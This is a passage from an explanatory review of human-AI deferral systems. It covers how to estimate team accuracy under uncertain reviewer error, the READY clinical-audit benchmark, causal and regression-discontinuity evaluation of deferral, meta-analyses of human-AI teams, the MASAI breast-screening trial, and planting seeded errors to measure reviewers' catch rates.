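| The team, with 12% reviewer error on deferred cases | 37 | 45 |

Random deferral gives an expected result between the AI alone and the reviewer alone. Comparing the team with random deferral therefore shows how much of the team's advantage comes from choosing the right cases, which in this example is nearly all of it.

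Comparing systems at a single deferral rate can make one look better than it is, so the developer should compute team accuracy at many levels of coverage, from 0%, where the reviewer decides every case, to 100%, where the AI does. The developer should choose the deferral threshold on one set of cases and measure team accuracy on another, because the threshold that scores best on any one set does so partly by chance.

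Counting errors equally can also hide a difference in how serious they are. Suppose the cases are purchases, and A's 37 errors are 14 missed frauds and 23 false alarms, while B's 45 are 9 missed frauds and 36 false alarms. If a missed fraud is as bad as 17.5 false alarms, the ratio used in the DeCCaF tests, A's errors are as bad as 268 false alarms and B's as bad as 193.5, so B is ahead again. But B also needs 150 more reviews, so A is better overall if a review costs more than about half as much as a false alarm.

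Last, the developer should replace the single figure for reviewer error with a range. If a study finds 12 errors on 100 deferred cases, the reviewer's true error rate could plausibly be from 6% to 20%, which includes the 6.7% at which A and B tie. If the study finds the same rate on 400 cases, the range narrows to between 9% and 16%, and A clearly makes fewer errors. Simulated reviewers are useful here because the developer can set their error rate to any value and find where the decision changes. The developer can do the same with the share of answers that arrive in time and with how much worse reviewers get as the queue grows.

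### A benchmark of the review a system needs

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask how much human review an AI system needs to reach a target accuracy. They tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the system reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives one of four verdicts and states its confidence. If its confidence is below a threshold, the audit goes to a clinician.

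For each system, half of the audits were used to find the threshold that needs the least review while keeping the estimated team accuracy at least five points above the target. That threshold was then fixed and applied to the other half. A system qualifies if the lower 95% confidence bound on its team accuracy reaches the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with the five-point margin, compared with 46% without it.

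No clinician reviewed any of the deferred audits. Chatrath and colleagues explicitly assume that clinicians resolve 90% of them correctly, whichever audits are deferred, and use that figure as the last factor in the team-accuracy identity. They repeat the whole analysis for success rates from 80% to 100%. The table shows some of the results for a target accuracy of 76%.

| System | Accuracy alone | Share reviewed if clinicians are right on 80% | on 90% | on 100% | Lowest clinician accuracy at which the 90% plan still qualifies |
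|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 10.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% | 15.5% | 66.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 41.6% | 29.6% | 25.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 68.8% | 39.2% | 27.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 73.1% | 44.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 74.1% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 65.9% | 100% | 67.7% | 29.1% | 78.6% |

The assumption about clinician accuracy changes the ranking here too. GPT-5.4 needs less review than GPT-5.6-Sol if clinicians are always right, but far more if they are right 80% of the time. The same change raises the share of audits that need review from 29% to 100% for Kimi-K2.7-Code, so a clinician does every audit and the AI contributes nothing. Averaged over all systems and targets, the share rises from 38.9% to 76.3%.

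The last column is the most useful for a hospital because it turns the assumption into a requirement the hospital can check. GPT-5.5 still qualifies if clinicians are right on two-thirds of the deferred audits. GPT-5.6-Luna, which is not in the table, needs them to be right on 89.0%, so it has almost no slack.

The weak point is the assumption that clinicians are right 90% of the time under every policy. Chatrath and colleagues note that this rate may vary, because a stricter policy sends clinicians harder cases, but their figures leave this out. Their results for Sonnet 5 imply that it was right on about 84% of the audits it kept and, if its overall accuracy was the same in both halves of the data, on only about 46% of those it deferred. To reach 90%, clinicians would have to be almost twice as accurate as the AI on the audits it found hardest. They may be, since they have training and can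 take their time, but accuracy drag is a reason to measure their accuracy on these audits.

Their confidence bound also treats the 90% as exactly known. If a hospital checked 100 reviews and found 90 correct, the lower bound on clinicians' accuracy would be about 84%. Chatrath and colleagues recommend using such a bound when the figure comes from data. At 84%, GPT-5.6-Luna would no longer qualify with its current threshold, nor would MiniMax-M3, which requires clinicians to be at least 85.1% accurate.

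### Measuring the effect of deferral in a running system

A live system has real reviewers, so it can provide the missing figure. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) treats deferral as an intervention, like a drug, and estimates how much it changes the accuracy of the final answers. Each case has two potential outcomes: whether the AI would be right and whether the reviewer would be right. Normally only one is on record, because either the AI or the reviewer decides the case, not both.

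For deferred cases it is often possible to have both. The reviewer has answered, and the developer can run the AI on the same case at little cost. The average effect of deferral on the deferred cases is then simply

$$\tau=e_D-h$$

where $e_D$ is the AI's error rate on those cases and $h$ is the reviewer's. By the break-even rule, deferral helps when $\tau$ is positive. With system A, if the AI would have got 35 of the 100 deferred cases wrong and the reviewer gets 12 wrong, $\tau$ is 23 points. Because A defers only a tenth of its cases, team accuracy rises by 2.3 points. A small change in team accuracy can therefore hide a large effect on the people whose cases go to review.

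Palomba and colleagues applied this to seven deferral methods on five datasets. At 90% coverage, deferral with the most accurate method for each dataset raised accuracy on the deferred cases by 26.5 points for CIFAR-10H photographs and 29.5 for hate speech tweets. The tweet figure is probably too high, because the simulated reviewer's answer was one of the votes that decided the correct label. On pictures of galaxies, deferral lowered accuracy on the deferred cases when coverage was below 70%. At higher coverage it seemed to help, but the gains were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

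The same calculation works for any group of cases. In chest X-rays at 80% coverage, deferral raised accuracy by 26.2 points for male patients, while the gain for female patients was smaller and not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefited men and not women, but that claim is stronger than the evidence allows. About 175 images were deferred at that coverage, and a gain that is significant in only one group doesn't prove that the two gains differ.

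Sometimes the AI's answers on the deferred cases aren't available. An outside auditor may not get them, or each call to the model may be expensive or have side effects. In other cases the human's answers are missing, as when a hospital gives some of its doctors' cases to an AI and wants to know how the doctors would have done on them. In both situations, Palomba and colleagues compare cases just on either side of the deferral threshold, which economists call a regression discontinuity design.

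Most deferral methods give each case a score $k$ and defer it if the score reaches a threshold $\kappa$. Two purchases with scores just below and just above $\kappa$ are almost alike, but the AI decides one and the reviewer decides the other. If $A(k)$ is the accuracy of the final answers at score $k$, the effect of deferring at the threshold is

$$\tau_{\text{threshold}}=\lim_{k\downarrow\kappa}A(k)\;-\;\lim_{k\uparrow\kappa}A(k)$$

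If the AI is right on 80% of cases just below the threshold and the reviewer is right on 86% of those just above it, deferral raises accuracy by 6 percentage points at the threshold. A positive effect suggests deferring more cases, and a negative one suggests deferring fewer. At the best threshold, the effect should be close to zero because the AI and the reviewer are equally accurate on cases near it. In the synthetic data, the effect was indistinguishable from zero at 40% and 50% coverage, where team accuracy peaked, compared with −35.6 points at 20% and +48.5 points at 60%.

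On real data, most of the estimates at the threshold were not statistically significant. The method uses only the cases near the threshold, and the test sets were small. The estimates also don't cover cases far above the threshold, which may be the ones that justify having reviewers.

The comparison also assumes that accuracy would change smoothly across the threshold if the same decision-maker handled both sides. Palomba and colleagues point out that this fails if reviewers put extra effort into deferred cases. For example, doctors who handle most of a hospital's cases themselves may try harder on those the AI passes to them. Their accuracy just above the threshold would then overstate how well they would do on similar cases in their usual workload. Auditors can check for some warning signs, such as a jump in the number of cases at the threshold, but nobody can test the assumption directly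 because the reviewer never answers the cases on the other side.

### Why old human decisions can mislead

If the deferral decision comes after the AI has finished its work, the developer can save the AI's answers once and test hundreds of thresholds on them, as Chatrath and colleagues did. But when a reviewer can step in partway, for instance to correct an agent's plan, the agent's later steps change too, so the developer has to rerun the agent for each policy.

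Replaying the *reviewer's* answers is riskier because it relies on the invariance assumption, that a reviewer answers a case the same way whichever other cases they are sent. The framework of Palomba and colleagues makes a more general version of this assumption, that the outcome of one case doesn't depend on what happens to the others. Their estimate is therefore valid for the current threshold but may not hold for a different one, because changing the threshold changes the reviewer's workload and mix of cases.

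Suppose that before choosing between A and B, a company runs a pilot in which analysts judge all 1,000 cases without time pressure. They misjudge 12 of the 100 cases that A defers and, on average, 7.5 of the 150 that only B defers. Replaying these answers gives 37 errors for A and 34.5 for B, so the company buys B. In use, B's queue is two and a half times as long as A's. If the longer queue raises the analysts' error rate by two percentage points on every case they see, B's team makes 39.5 errors, and A would have been the better choice. The company couldn't have learned this from the replay, because the analysts in the pilot never worked through either queue.

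A live experiment can measure how analysts react to each threshold. The company could run both thresholds and assign them at random, but it has to randomise whole shifts or whole reviewers. If it randomised single cases, every analyst would work through a mix of the two queues, and the experiment couldn't measure their reaction to either one. Randomising by shift needs more data, since twenty shifts count as only twenty observations for this purpose, however many cases each one contains.

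### Evidence from whole teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest collection of experiments on human-AI teams, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

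Teams beat people working alone by an average effect size of 0.64, which is medium to large, but scored 0.23 below whichever member was better alone. Teams did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI was better. One set of experiments with the same interface and kind of participants shows both patterns. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

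These averages are weak evidence about deferral. In more than 95% of the teams, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results mostly concern advice and approval. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their teams outperformed the best member by 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams, because the team has to beat the higher of its members' two measured scores, which is partly luck when the members are about equally good.

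Some later evidence on advice is more positive. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case. Teams did somewhat better in those conditions, with an estimated advantage of 0.34 over the rest, though the interval just included zero. Where the AI also explained its answers, the advantage was 0.60. No study deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. The finding is encouraging for training programmes, but in daily work reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, so the experiments without feedback may be more realistic.

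Another possible cause is that people misjudge how much new information the AI adds. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions didn't improve average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found that teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better member by 0.35. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes, by contrast, that the loss against the better member disappeared when the 2024 analysis was restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams did better where people and the AI divided the work, as they do under deferral, although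 this is a correlation. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for *AutoAnalysis*, and the human checks on them were small.

The update also shows that researchers rarely measure the AI alone, which they did for only 171 of its 1,955 results. The other 91% can show whether AI helps people, but not whether the team does better than the AI would by itself.

Randomised trials in real workplaces are the strongest evidence. A large one in breast screening, the Swedish MASAI trial, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, and two radiologists read those with the highest scores while one read the rest. The radiologists could see the AI's assessment. This is closer to approval than to pure deferral, because a person still read every image, but the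 AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists did.

The final results, published in *The Lancet* in early 2026, include the rate of interval cancers, which can't be worked out from reviewers' own records. These are cancers found between screening rounds, including those that the readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that the AI group was not meaningfully worse. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found a larger share of the cancers (80.5% compared with 73.8%), with the same rate of false alarms.

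The trial needed no model of reviewer error and no invariance assumption, because the radiologists worked under the policy being tested. Its result therefore includes the effects of any automation bias, fatigue and reaction to the new mix of cases, but can't be used to separate them. The trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it didn't measure how much the remaining human readings contributed. It took years, partly because interval cancers take up to two years to appear, and a company that updates its model every few months could not wait that long.

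### Planting known errors in a live queue

A quicker way to check reviewers at work is to plant cases with known answers among the real ones, without telling the reviewers which they are. In an approval queue, the tester inserts wrong AI answers, called *seeded errors*. In a deferral queue, the tester inserts old cases whose correct answers are now certain.

Seeded errors can also give an estimate of how many real errors get through. Suppose a tester plants 50 errors in a month and reviewers catch 30 of them, or 60%. In the same month, reviewers also reject 90 real answers that turn out to be wrong. If reviewers catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, then

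$$\text{real errors}\approx\frac{\text{real errors caught}}{\text{share of seeded errors caught}}=\frac{90}{0.6}=150$$

so about 60 got through. With only 50 seeds, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 45% to 74%, and the number that got through anywhere from 32 to 109.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the real ones. Accuracy drag makes the errors an AI misses harder for people to catch too, so planting obvious mistakes makes reviewers look better than they are. If reviewers in the example catch 60% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, there were 225 real errors, and 135 got through, not the estimated 60. The AI's own past mistakes are the most realistic errors to plant, but they are a biased sample because an archive contains only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

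Planting too many errors changes the behaviour that the test is meant to measure. Suppose 1% of 1,000 answers are wrong and the tester adds 50 seeds. The share of wrong answers rises to nearly 6%, and reviewers who see more errors become more willing to reject answers. By the formula for a criterion that moves with the mix, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2, a neutral criterion on an even mix, and the prevalence effect measured in the mammography study ($\gamma=0.10$) catches about 76% of errors during the test and 71% on an ordinary day. The tester can avoid this by planting seeds slowly, as that study did, but would have to spread 50 seeds over about 50,000 answers to keep the share of errors close to 1%.

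A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 seeded errors, so the tester also has to include answers known to be right and count how many the reviewer rejects. Without that count, a low catch rate could mean either that the reviewer struggles to tell right answers from wrong ones or that they tend to approve answers. Anthropic's experiment doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so it leaves this question open.

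Reviewers may take more care once they know that seeds exist. If the seeding is permanent, the extra care also protects real cases. After a one-off test it may fade, and the measured catch rate will then be too high for later work. If reviewers also learn the answer to each seed, they may get better mainly at the kind of error the tester plants, as people did in the experiment with probe trials. A rising score on seeds is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are catching more errors of other kinds.

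Each planted case also takes a reviewer's time and lengthens the queue for real cases. If the reviewer misses it, a safeguard has to stop it from taking effect. Software can refuse to run a planted command that a programmer approves. It is harder to guarantee that a planted mammogram never leads a clinic to call in a real woman, or that an invented fraud never blocks a real customer's card.
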